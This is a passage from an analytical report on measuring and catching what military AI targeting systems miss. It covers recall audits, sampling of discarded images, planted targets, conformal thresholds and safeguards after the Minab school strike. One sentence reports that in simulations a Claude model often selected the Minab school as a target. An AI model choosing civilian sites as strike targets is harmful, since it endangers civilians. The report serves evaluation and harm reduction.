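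Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. A later investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries and linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. The investigation also relied on Airwars data, so it is not independent support. The looser rules took effect about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes both old and new rules.

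*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the Somali data, but the data don't show that Maven increased harm either. Maven was partly intended to find more targets, so it may have contributed to the extra strikes. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors also contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

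People still lost information after Maven arrived. The Intercept (2023) reports that a strike on 1 April 2018 killed a woman and a child, but that the military's investigation found the forces had followed standard procedures. During the strike, the people watching disagreed about how many people were in the vehicle, and nobody passed on the disagreement, according to the investigation file (The Intercept, *Attachment 3-2*). Neither source shows whether the force used Maven that day.

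### The van at Barisha

Software can also find something that people missed and still contribute to a wrongful strike. On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

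The vehicle was a van carrying three men. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and the third man, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand. Barakat says the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The Pentagon maintained that they were enemy fighters who had ignored warning shots.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examined the military's report, which NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. An aircraft fired the warning shots only 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, so the driver, travelling at 15 miles an hour on a dark road, had two or three seconds to react. A pilot thought that explosions after the strike meant there were weapons on board, but the investigators could not establish what had exploded. NPR found no evidence beyond the troops' split-second judgement that the men were fighters,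 and the investigators apparently never contacted Barakat.

If Shabibi's account is right, Maven's detector did what its builders wanted, but a label such as "vehicle" does not indicate who is inside. A better detector would have found the same van. The troops needed time to watch it or a way to stop it without firing missiles.

The detection's effect is also uncertain. The van was driving towards American troops about 340 metres ahead, so someone might well have noticed it within seconds anyway. The military report describes troops watching the van turn onto their road, but the public accounts don't establish whether they looked because of Maven. The Pentagon was reinvestigating the strike by August 2024, according to GPB's *The Baghdadi raid files*, but has never released the results.

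### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give two staffs of equal size and experience the same incoming data and the same deadline, with only one staff using the software. Both would need to work under realistic conditions, including night shifts, incomplete databases and more material than they could read. The staff without the software should be allowed to use ordinary searches and sampling, because comparing the software with no filter would overstate its benefit.

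The organisers would also need to know which items mattered before either staff started. The score should cover decisions as well as detections. If the staff with software finds 20 more trucks but misses the families in the warehouse, a count of objects would rank it first, but the cost rule might rank it last. The test should include enemy deception and unfamiliar terrain, with several runs of each, because a single missed item could decide the result of one exercise.

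For past wars, researchers would need records the Pentagon hasn't published, showing which strikes used Maven, what it displayed, which rules applied and how long people spent checking. They could then compare strikes made with and without the software under the same rules. But commanders may have used Maven more often for urgent or difficult targets, so even with complete records, this comparison would be less reliable than a test that assigned the software at random.

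## How can one measure what a system has missed?

Recall, the share of important items that a system flags, is hard to measure from past results because people usually label only the items that the software showed them, and those include none of its misses. In the first section's example, 100 of 10,000 images mattered, and the 500 that the software flagged included 70 of them. The analysts labeled only those 500, so recall calculated from their labels is 70 out of 70, or 100%, although the true figure is 70%.

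Testers usually make this error less obviously, by testing a new model on images that analysts labelled while using the old one. If the new model flags 63 of the 70 known images, its recall appears to be 90%, but if it also misses the 30 images the old model missed, its true recall is 63%. If the new model instead found 20 of those 30 images, testers who treated every unlabelled image as unimportant would count this improvement as 20 false alarms.

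Medical researchers have called this problem verification bias since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors often order the definitive test for a disease only when a patient already looks ill, so the figures leave out the sick patients they sent home untested.

Labels from the flagged items alone, however many there are, cannot put a useful limit on the number of misses. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases. In one, nothing in the discard pile (all the items that the system scored below its threshold) matters, and in the other, everything in it does. The flagged items and their labels are the same in both cases, so any calculation that uses only them gives the same limit in both. To hold in the second case, that limit must be at least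 the size of the whole pile.

High precision, the share of flags that are correct, doesn't show that a system misses little either. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) examined a language model that had marked which of 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements offered remote work. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, but it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others, so anyone who checked only its flags would have thought it very reliable. It tended to find jobs that mentioned remote work at the top of a short advertisement and miss those that mentioned it once in a long one. The missed jobs paid about 8% more. For the same reason, a system could easily miss an analyst's remark about washing lines at the end of a long traffic report.

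Military labels can have this bias too. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports that Rear Admiral Michael Baker of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) said in June 2026 that computer vision helps analysts know which images to look at, and that the agency feeds the analysts' observations back into its AI. Unless the agency also labels images that the software passed over, the new training data will contain many of the old model's detections and few of its misses. Public accounts do not establish whether the agency labels those images.

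### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers have long had to estimate what a search has missed. In a large American lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions, and software does much of the sorting. The other side wants to know what the software left out. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021), the plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the "null set", the lawyers' term for the documents set aside as irrelevant. Such a sample can be used to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of the null set that is actually relevant.

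The same test would work for images. In an invented case, a system shows analysts 1,000 images, of which 800 matter, and discards 99,000. An auditor draws 1,500 of the discarded images at random and finds that 3 of them matter, an elusion rate of 0.2%. The estimates are

missed = 99,000 × 3/1,500 = 198

recall = 800 / (800 + 198) = 80%

Both estimates depend on three images, so chance affects them greatly. The 95% interval, a range that would contain the true number in at least 95% of such audits, runs from about 41 to 579 missed images. Recall could therefore be as high as 95% or as low as 58%.

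Real audits have the same difficulty. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on software testing, a model first removed papers that looked irrelevant. The reviewers checked 207 of these exclusions and found one mistake. At that rate, the model would have wrongly removed about nine of the 1,860 unchecked papers, with an interval from about 0 to 50.

A system can have missed many items even when an audit sample contains no misses. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, if a random sample of n items contains no misses, the elusion rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,500 images that is 0.2%, which again allows 198 missed images. To show that recall is at least 95%, the auditor would have to check about 7,000 images and find no misses.

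People can also choose a sample size out of habit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points. For 99,000 images, that margin is 1,980 images, more than twice the number of important images the system found. The margin is narrower when misses are rare. At an elusion rate of 0.2%, it is about 0.18 points, or 177 images, which is nearly as many as the estimated 198 misses.

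Sampling only the discard pile also misses mistakes made by the people who reviewed the rest. To catch both the software's mistakes and the reviewers', the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), ordered a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that the reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded from review. An expert had to label all 3,000 without knowing which group any document came from. Scaling up each result to the size of its group estimates how many relevant documents were found, wrongly rejected and never reviewed. Recall is the first number divided by the sum of all three.

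Sampling only what the software discarded can greatly overstate recall. In a hypothetical case from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, such a sample gives a recall of 76%, but the estimate falls by more than half once it includes the reviewers' own errors. A military force that used the same method would fail to count every real launcher that an analyst had dismissed as a tractor.

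The court's order treats a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but it also requires the parties to examine what the missed documents contain. This rule is sensible for armed forces too, because missing 1% of reports can do more harm than missing 20% if the 1% includes the only picture of the tents and the 20% only repeats other reports.

Auditors can also sample continuously. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this with a filter for low-quality posts. Staff review most posts that score above the threshold and a random selection of those below it. The system records each post's chance of selection, and a post with a one-in-50 chance counts as 50 posts in the estimate. Of the hard cases that reach it, the filter passes 42% without review and misses an estimated 13% of the bad posts. Gao and colleagues warn that retraining a model only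 on the feedback available can amplify its blind spots.

All of these methods require stored data to sample, so a satellite or drone that filters its data on board would have to keep a random share of what it would otherwise discard.

### A million tiles again

Random sampling works badly when the important items are very rare. In the second section's example, a force searched one million satellite tiles for 100 launchers, and its higher threshold left 30 of them among 998,930 unflagged tiles. A random sample of 1,500 of those tiles has less than a 5% chance of containing a launcher. To find three on average, the auditor would have to check about 100,000 tiles.

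Sampling more heavily from tiles that scored just below the threshold helps, because a detector that ranks well will have most of its misses there. About 25 of the 30 lost launchers scored between the lower and higher thresholds. The auditor could take 1,000 tiles from that band and 500 from below it.

| Part of the discard pile | Tiles | Launchers | Tiles sampled | Launchers in the sample, on average | Each one found counts as |
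|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Between the two thresholds | 9,024 | 25 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 9 |
| Below both | 989,906 | 5 | 500 | 0.003 | 1,980 |

With the same 1,500 checks, the auditor now finds about three launchers instead of almost certainly none, and can estimate the near misses. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise reports that sampling guided by a model's score is more efficient than uniform sampling for meeting a recall target. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) samples only above a cutoff score, on the expectation that almost nothing important falls below it.

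That expectation is the weak point. If the auditor finds no launchers in the 500 tiles from the bottom of the pile, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 5,900 launchers in that part of the pile. Finding one would raise the estimate by 1,980. The bottom of the pile is also where a detector's worst errors end up when it is confidently wrong, such as the second section's launcher disguised as a civilian truck.

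Choosing tiles cleverly does not eliminate the need to check many of them. To rule out ten or more launchers in the bottom part with 95% confidence, a simple random audit would have to check about 256,000 tiles and find no launchers. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof implies that even an audit that chose each tile using earlier results would need to check roughly 90,000 on average, if its guarantee had to hold for every possible pattern of misses. A force can accept a weaker guarantee, but it should then state which pattern of misses it has assumed.

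### Mistakes in the audit

An audit's accuracy depends on its reviewers' labels. Reviewers search for rare items in a long series of empty pictures, and under those conditions Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed 30% of the targets. If the auditor in the earlier example also missed 30%, the estimate of 198 lost images should have been about 283, and recall would be 74% instead of 80%. An auditor can also overestimate the loss, since wrongly marking one harmless image in 1,000 as important adds 99 to the estimate.

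Reviewers also disagree about what is relevant. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a case study of 45,004 documents from the American opioid litigation. The first team of lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that a senior expert later judged relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the team had accepted. The original study had reported 88% recall for a generative AI tool and 64% for an older machine-learning tool. Cormack and Grossman found that most of this gap came from comparing the tools on different tasks and against different people's judgments of relevance. When they compared the tools on the same task, the older one did at least as well.

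An auditor who knows that the software scored an image at 0.02 may look at it less carefully. Blind labelling, which hides the score from the auditor, removes this source of error. Farahat looked for a similar effect in job advertisements, comparing how a reader coded them with and without the salary in view. With the salary visible, the reader's codes changed about three times as steeply with pay, although the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

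### Two detectors and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for two detectors that search the same images. If detector A finds 80 launchers, detector B finds 60, and 48 appear on both lists, then B found 48 of A's 80, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all launchers, and it found 60, the total is

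80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together the detectors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different launchers, so both missed 8. The method takes little work because nobody has to search what the detectors discarded, though people still have to confirm that the listed launchers are real.

The calculation assumes that B is as likely to find a launcher that A missed as one that A found. This is often untrue, because the same nets, shadows and unusual angles lower both detectors' scores. If there are another 40 launchers under nets, and neither detector can find them, the two lists and the estimate of 100 stay the same, but the true total is 140. The pair's recall is then 66%, not the calculated 92%.

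The speech recognisers in the third section had shared blind spots of this kind. When one of them missed a word, the other two caught it only 54% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been nearly 90% even for the rarest words. Two detectors with very different strengths cause the opposite error. If one works best in open country and the other in woods, their lists overlap little, so the estimated total is too high.

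Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an exact formula for the share that two detectors both miss:

share missed by both = share A misses × share of those that B also misses

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. Testers cannot calculate the second factor, 0.4, from the launchers that A or B found. They need a set of launchers that people located without help from either detector, for instance from captured documents or a site visit. Without such a set, a tester who uses two similar detectors should treat the estimated number of misses as a minimum.

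### Planted targets

Many airports test their baggage screeners by inserting pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags and recording whether the screeners report them. A military force could similarly insert pictures of launchers into its image queue, or add a false report that families are in a warehouse to a copy of its archive. If it planted 200 launchers and the system flagged 150, recall on the planted launchers would be 75%, with an interval from about 68% to 81%. A random sample of real tiles would require a very large number of checks to produce such a narrow interval. Planted items can also test every step up to the commander's summary, including the work people do along the way.

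The result holds only for the kinds of items that the testers thought to plant. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) planted errors in clinical trial reports and found that one version of its checking tool caught more than 99% of them. But the tool had rules for every type of error planted, so the study describes the figure as recall within its own library. Similarly, testers who plant only launchers from last year's war learn little about whether the system would miss a newer model.

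Planted images can also be too easy or too hard to detect. A launcher pasted onto a field may have sharp edges or a shadow that points the wrong way, and a detector may respond to these flaws instead of the launcher. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so a test session full of launchers will overstate how well analysts do on an ordinary day. Someone must also remove every planted item before it can reach a real target list.

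### Which misses count for more

A single recall figure counts all misses equally. The first remedy is to report recall separately for each type. The second section's detector flagged 68 of 90 common launchers (76%) and 2 of 10 new ones (20%). With only ten examples of the new type, the 95% confidence interval for the 20% figure runs from 3% to 56%. Testers who care about a rare type need to collect more examples of that type, because enlarging the whole sample would add mostly common launchers.

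The second remedy is to weight each item by the cost of missing it. If missing a new launcher is five times as bad as missing a common one, cost-weighted recall is

(68 × 1 + 2 × 5) / (90 × 1 + 10 × 5) = 78/140 = 56%

At 20 times as bad, it is 37%. The result depends heavily on the chosen weight, and testers can easily pick one that makes their product look good. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on testing AI tools that screen medical literature, recommends that researchers state and justify their weight, even when it is 1. For tools in use, it also recommends that they agree in advance with the people affected on how much lost evidence is acceptable.

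People weight misses by their consequences, even when nobody asks them to. In the first experiment of *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), 33 volunteers viewed sequences of railway images in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected, and rated the AI from 0 to 100. They gave it 95 on average when it found everyone, 66 when it missed people who were harder to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain sight.

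The missed person's position affected the ratings more than anything else. The average rating was 36.3 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks close to the train, and 81.9 when the missed person was far away and clear of the tracks. The volunteers had been told that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. Müller warns that such ratings may reflect more than the AI's performance on its assigned task.

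For a military test, the volunteers' instinct is partly right. A missed person on the tracks is worse, and a recall figure that ignores this is a poor guide to harm. But the volunteers also gave lower ratings for obvious misses than for understandable ones, and a missed launcher is just as dangerous in plain sight as under a net. An evaluator who sets the weights before looking at the results can count how much harm a miss could cause and leave out how obvious it was.

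### A threshold with a guarantee

The methods described so far measure misses after somebody has set a threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes how to choose a threshold that keeps the average miss rate below a given limit. The method works with any scoring model, however bad, and needs only a set of items known to matter.

With 199 pictures of launchers and a limit of 10%, the procedure is short. The tester runs the detector on all 199, ranks them by score and uses the 20th-lowest score as the threshold, so that at most 19 of the 199 fall below it. If the next launcher comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The system misses it only if it takes one of the lowest 20, and the chance of that is at most 20/200, or 10%. In general, the rule is

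(launchers below the threshold + 1) / (launchers tested + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 makes the limit harder to meet when the sample is small. A limit of 1% requires a sample of at least 99 launchers, even if the detector finds every one.

The guarantee covers only misses. A poor detector can meet it only with a very low threshold, which might flag 10,000 tiles when the analysts have time to review 1,100. If the staff then raise the threshold to shorten the queue, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee is also an average over all launchers, so a detector can meet it and still miss most launchers of a new type. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) extends the method to separate groups, but a force needs examples from each group to use it.

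The method's larger weakness is that it assumes the next launcher comes from the same source as the ones in the test, which is no longer true under distribution shift. Lekhak and colleagues' landmine experiment did not use this method, but it suggests how much such a shift could raise the miss rate. At the same threshold, one detector's miss rate rose from 19% in Italy to 81% in the United States.

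Mathematicians can extend the guarantee to shifted data by adding a correction that grows with the difference between the two sources. *CRC-Screen* (2026) measured such differences in software that screens orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences. It left one biological family at a time out of the preparation and tested the software on that family, much as a military force might meet a new family of weapons. The differences ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the correction were that large, a promised limit of 5% would rise to between 24% and 49%, too loose to be very useful.

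Another approach gives more weight to test items that resemble the new data. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) assumes the right weights are known, but a staff on the first day of a war would have to guess them. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) adds that very uneven weights may require a larger test set. No weighting can help with a kind of launcher that the test set does not contain. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) notes that distribution shift tends to break all such guarantees. The method is therefore most useful when conditions stay close to those of the test, and an enemy who studies the detector will try to move its equipment outside them.

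### Replaying a crisis

A force can also run the records of a past crisis through a current system, in their original order, to see what it would have shown. A replay of the night of 6 October 2023 would show whether and when a current ranker would put the activation of Israeli SIM cards at the top of its list. Unlike a test set of labelled tanks, a replay directly tests whether the system ranks significant reports highly, because analysts now know which reports should have changed the decision.

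However, if a language model's training data includes news from after the attack, it probably includes many articles about the SIM cards, and the model could rank the report highly for that reason alone. Cormack and Grossman raise a milder form of this concern about their opioid documents. They note that results from the opioid litigation may not carry over to cases that nobody has written about, because the litigation drew so much press coverage. *LLM4SCREENLIT* recommends that every study report whether its test data could have leaked into a model's training data.

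Changing the names and dates only partly solves the problem, because a model may still recognise five famous signs if they appear in their original order. Testing a model trained only on text from before the crisis would be safer, but that model would be older than the one in use. The best test material is probably a crisis that never became public, such as an attack that the other side called off. Intelligence agencies likely have many such cases in their archives, though they may have misclassified some, as Israeli officers seem to have done with Hamas's cancelled attacks.

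The test also needs many ordinary nights, because a ranker that put every report about SIM cards first would do very well on the night of 6 October but raise an alarm every few weeks. Crises are rare, so there are few to replay. A system that passes five replays out of five could still have a true success rate of only 48%, by the same kind of 95% interval as before. A replay can include only what somebody recorded at the time, so it could not show what Arabic speakers would have heard on the field radios that Unit 8200 had stopped monitoring.

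### What armed forces have published

Public documents contain much more about how military bodies organise their testing than about what the tests find. The clearest example is NGA's programme to accredit computer-vision models, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, comes mainly from satellite and aerial images. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, announced a pilot at the end of August 2024, intended to set a government standard for assessing how robust and reliable such models are. SpaceNews described the goal as guidelines for evaluating the models' performance and accuracy.

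According to NGA (2024), accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". The announcement gives no minimum recall or maximum miss rate and does not mention sampling discarded images. By 2026 the agency was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, a repost of a SpaceNews report.

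Checking the procedure is worthwhile, because a recall figure means little if the test was unsound. But a model from a well-run programme can still miss most of the targets in a country that the tests did not cover. Accreditation would be more informative if it included the recall for each terrain, season and type of equipment in the test.

Another NGA project is relevant to the kind of error that preceded the strike on the school in Minab. In 2026 the agency asked companies for software that automatically finds changes anywhere in the world, so that analysts no longer have to choose the areas to compare. MeriTalk's *NGA Seeks AI-Powered Tech for Global GEOINT Change Detection* lists what the software must report for each change, including its location, date, source and a confidence score. The article mentions no requirement to measure how many real changes the software misses. Confidence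 scores cannot show this, because the software gives them only to the changes it reports.

The public accuracy figures for Ukraine's system and for Maven do not show whether or how anyone counted the misses. No armed force appears to have published an estimate of misses, with an uncertainty interval, based on a sample of what its system discarded.

Forces may well do such audits in secret, and they have a good reason not to publish the results, since an enemy could use a table of recall by equipment type to work out what to hide and how. But an agency could disclose its method, including how many discarded items it samples, how often, and whether the people who label them work blind, without revealing any weakness of its detectors.

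## What can catch a wrongly down-ranked item before it affects a mission?

An audit of 1,500 randomly chosen images out of 99,000 discarded ones has a 1.5% chance of including the one that should stop tomorrow's strike. To find that image in time, staff need to run checks on the target itself before anyone approves it.

### When a record is too old to trust

The simplest check is to flag old records. The right age limit depends on how often places change and how much harm an error would do, so a single limit for every record, such as five years, is arbitrary.

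In the warehouse example, a strike was worthwhile only if the building was more than 91% likely to be a military store with no civilians inside. Suppose the entry was certainly right when somebody wrote it, 1% of such buildings change use each year, and every change brings civilians in. The probability that the entry is still right after t years is

0.99^t

which falls to 91% after about nine and a half years. If the building might now be a full school, and hitting it would cost 1,000 units instead of 100, the strike would need a probability of 99%. The entry would then be too old after one year. A force could estimate the real rate of change from its own corrections, such as the several thousand North Korean records that American agencies began updating in 2017.

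The age flag takes almost no effort to display, and nearly all the work is in the checks that follow. It has to count from the date of the newest image or report that supports the label. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019 without correcting its entry, so a flag that counted from the last review would have reset each time. The evidence for age flags is mixed, since warnings reportedly appeared before the Minab strike and senior officers bypassed them.

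### Current images and public sources

Automatic image comparison can catch a change that nobody has recorded. Software lines up two pictures of the same place and marks the differences, including many harmless ones caused by shadows, seasons and parked cars. The older picture has to be the one analysts used when they labeled the site. The school at Minab was visibly separate from the base by about 2017, so comparing a 2019 picture with one from 2026 would have shown little new construction. According to Just Security, Centcom officers reportedly created the coordinates from old data without checking it against current images.

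Images often don't show what a building is used for, but public sources may. The Minab school had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times in June describes a proposal to check targets automatically against sites such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. The Pentagon introduced a similar effort using AI agents that month.

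The school stood less than 100 yards from the naval base, so a map search that extends even slightly beyond each target will also flag many real military sites. The example in the Minab section had 1,000 targets, of which 10 were no longer military, and age warnings on 700, including all 10. Suppose a map search flags 200 targets with a school, clinic or mosque on or near the site, including 8 of the 10. If the two flags are unrelated among the targets that are still military, about 142 targets carry both.

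| Flag | Targets flagged | No longer military | Share | Hours to check, at two each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Age | 700 | 10 | 1.4% | 1,400 |
| Map | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 400 |
| Both | about 142 | 8 | 5.6% | 284 |

Staff should start with the 142 records picked out by the combined flags, but the flags are a poor reason to skip the other 558 old records. Those still include two sites that are no longer military, and checking them is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than 278 times as bad as a wasted check.

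A search of public sources would probably miss families who have moved into a warehouse, because they have no website. Public information can also be wrong. 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts* describes an anonymous X account that identified a site in Yemen as a Houthi base before a bombing, then apologised after local media reported civilian deaths. A defence official said the military does not select targets from such posts. A sensible rule is to use public sources to prompt a check but never to confirm a target. A site wrongly mapped as a school would then waste some analysts' time, although an enemy could exploit the rule by marking every depot as a school.

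### Searching for reasons to reject a target

Staff can also give a second model the file on a proposed target and tell it to search for reasons to reject the target. This can recover items that the first search left out because of how the analyst phrased the question. The remark about washing lines, for example, ranked 23rd only because the analyst had asked about military activity. A second model could find it with the same search software by searching for information about residents.

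A separate search is useful because the main system is used for a different purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, says in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. A team that judges its software by the number of targets it generates has little reason to notice that it rejects too few of them.

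The evidence for using models to look for reasons to reject a target is thin. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, an American intelligence research programme to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions, but give no results. The Vals AI simulations, in which Claude Opus 5.5 often selected the Minab school, tested models that were choosing targets, which is a different task. A better test would put a disqualifying fact in some target files, then count how often the model found it and how often it objected to valid targets. If the list has 990 valid targets and 10 invalid ones, a model that objects to 10% of the valid targets would give staff 99 needless checks and at most 10 useful ones.

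Israeli military intelligence has tried a human version of this safeguard. After the surprise attack of 1973, it set up a devil's advocate unit to argue against the accepted view. The unit still existed when Hamas attacked in October 2023, so organised disagreement does not guarantee that commanders will change their minds.

### Referring unfamiliar inputs to a person

A detector may give an object a low score because its training data contained nothing similar. One common safeguard turns each new image into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the lists for the training images. If the nearest lists are far away, the software sends the image to an analyst. Because this distance doesn't depend on the model's confidence, the check can also catch some errors that the model scored highly.

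The cost is a longer queue. Suppose 10,000 images arrive in a day, 200 of them are unfamiliar, and analysts can review 500. If the safeguard refers 80% of the unfamiliar images and wrongly refers 5% of the others, the number of referrals is

0.80 × 200 + 0.05 × 9,800 = 650

which is more than the whole review budget. On the first day in a new country nearly every image may be unfamiliar, and the safeguard would refer about 8,000. Nobody could review them all, but the sudden jump would at least warn the staff not to rely on the model there. The method also does little against good disguises. A launcher that looks like an ordinary civilian truck will be close to the pictures of trucks in the training data.

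### Keeping the route back to the source

If every sentence in a summary links to its source passage, a reader can catch invented statements and see when three products all copied one database entry. These links don't reveal omissions, so the software also needs to list every report about the target that the summary did not use. For the warehouse, this list would include the road-traffic report with the remark about washing lines, provided that the software had connected the report to the building. Lin and colleagues built a tool that checks hospital summaries for omissions in roughly this way, and clinicians confirmed many of the omissions it found.

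The list takes time to read, and some readers lack the clearance to open a secret source. The link can still show them the source's date and origin, which is enough to reveal a stale or repeated record.

Keeping raw data also helps, because a force can rescore material its software scored low when it has a better model or a new question. Video at 15 megabits a second takes up 6.75 gigabytes an hour. If each of the 100,000 drone streams that Ukraine's system processes in a month lasted an hour, they would fill 675 terabytes. A defence ministry can store that much, but a drone can't send its video back while its radio link is jammed.

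Re-examining data has revealed things that were missed the first time. In February 2023, General VanHerck said that his command had not detected earlier Chinese balloons near North America, and that intelligence agencies had identified them afterwards from other collected data. The balloons had left long before then. Re-scoring helps a mission only if it happens before the decision, for instance when a site is first added to a strike list.

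### Objections that require an answer

Sometimes a person has already noticed the problem, as the analyst at Minab did in 2019 and V. did in Unit 8200 in 2023. They needed a way to get their warnings to someone who was required to respond.

Such a route could attach the objection to the target's entry, where everyone who opens the entry will see it, and keep the target off strike lists until a named officer answers in writing. An analyst who disagrees with the answer should be able to appeal to somebody outside that chain of command. V.'s main obstacle was reportedly a single lieutenant colonel, so a reply from that same officer would not have helped.

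The US State Department has had a formal route of this kind, the Dissent Channel, since 1971. Under its rules, a diplomat who objects to a policy should normally get a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, but nobody has to change the policy. That is far too slow for a night like 6 October 2023. It would have been fast enough for the Minab analyst, who wrote the remark about seven years before the strike. A force could use a slow route for sites that stay on its lists for years and a much faster one for warnings of an attack.

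Each objection takes a senior officer's time, and some will be mistaken. Junior analysts may stay silent if they expect objecting to hurt their careers. The case for this safeguard rests mostly on failures where people had no good way to object, so nobody can say how many errors it would catch.

### What changed after Minab

Since the strike, Palantir has worked with Centcom and the Pentagon's Maven office to revise the system in dozens of ways, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes a September 2026 Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. 72news.ru, which relays the same Bloomberg report through a Russian news agency, adds that the AI will check further data to clarify a building's function.

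Centcom also added more open-source intelligence about where civilians are and strengthened the rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike. In October it held a symposium with technical experts and some foreign allies on reducing civilian harm, The Straits Times reports.

The only public evidence that the new functions work comes from one unnamed person, who told Bloomberg for its September investigation in the Los Angeles Times that the re-review had already caught some anomalies. No account reports how many anomalies it caught, how many were real errors, or how many errors the software missed. Palantir also has a commercial interest in whether the functions work. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company's message to Washington focuses on civilian protection. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account of the Minab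 inquiry inaccurate, according to Banner & Backbone's *Palantalk*.

Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. If it flags the warehouse and staff remove the building from today's list, the database will continue to describe it as an ammunition store. Another headquarters may use that entry next month, perhaps with software that lacks the new checks. The limit makes sense because software that could rewrite official records could also spread its own mistakes through them. As a compromise, each flag could open a correction request that the organisation responsible for the entry has to close, but public accounts do not mention such an arrangement.

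72news.ru reports that some defence officials and outside experts privately think there is a high chance of another Minab. Their pessimism seems reasonable as long as the main database is old, people have to correct it by hand, and commanders can approve a target despite a warning.

### When people ignore the flags

The main objection to all these flags is that people will learn to ignore them. Hospitals have long had this problem, known as alert fatigue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, but each needless alert gives people another reason to dismiss the next one. General reminders don't help much either. In Skitka's flight experiments, the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no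 measurable effect on omission errors.

One option is to make some flags block approval until somebody resolves them. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly unavoidable blocking alert in a randomised trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert appeared when a doctor ordered a risky combination of two drugs. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of the blocking alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

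A military block would have the same benefit and the same danger. The danger is that an enemy launcher may fire while its target file waits for a check. Commanders would therefore need an emergency override, and the force should record who uses it and why. Commanders should rarely need the override for a planned strike on a building.

Before the Minab strike, a senior officer's approval was reportedly enough to clear the block on a site with an age warning. A stronger rule would require new evidence, such as an image from the past week that somebody has examined for signs of civilians.

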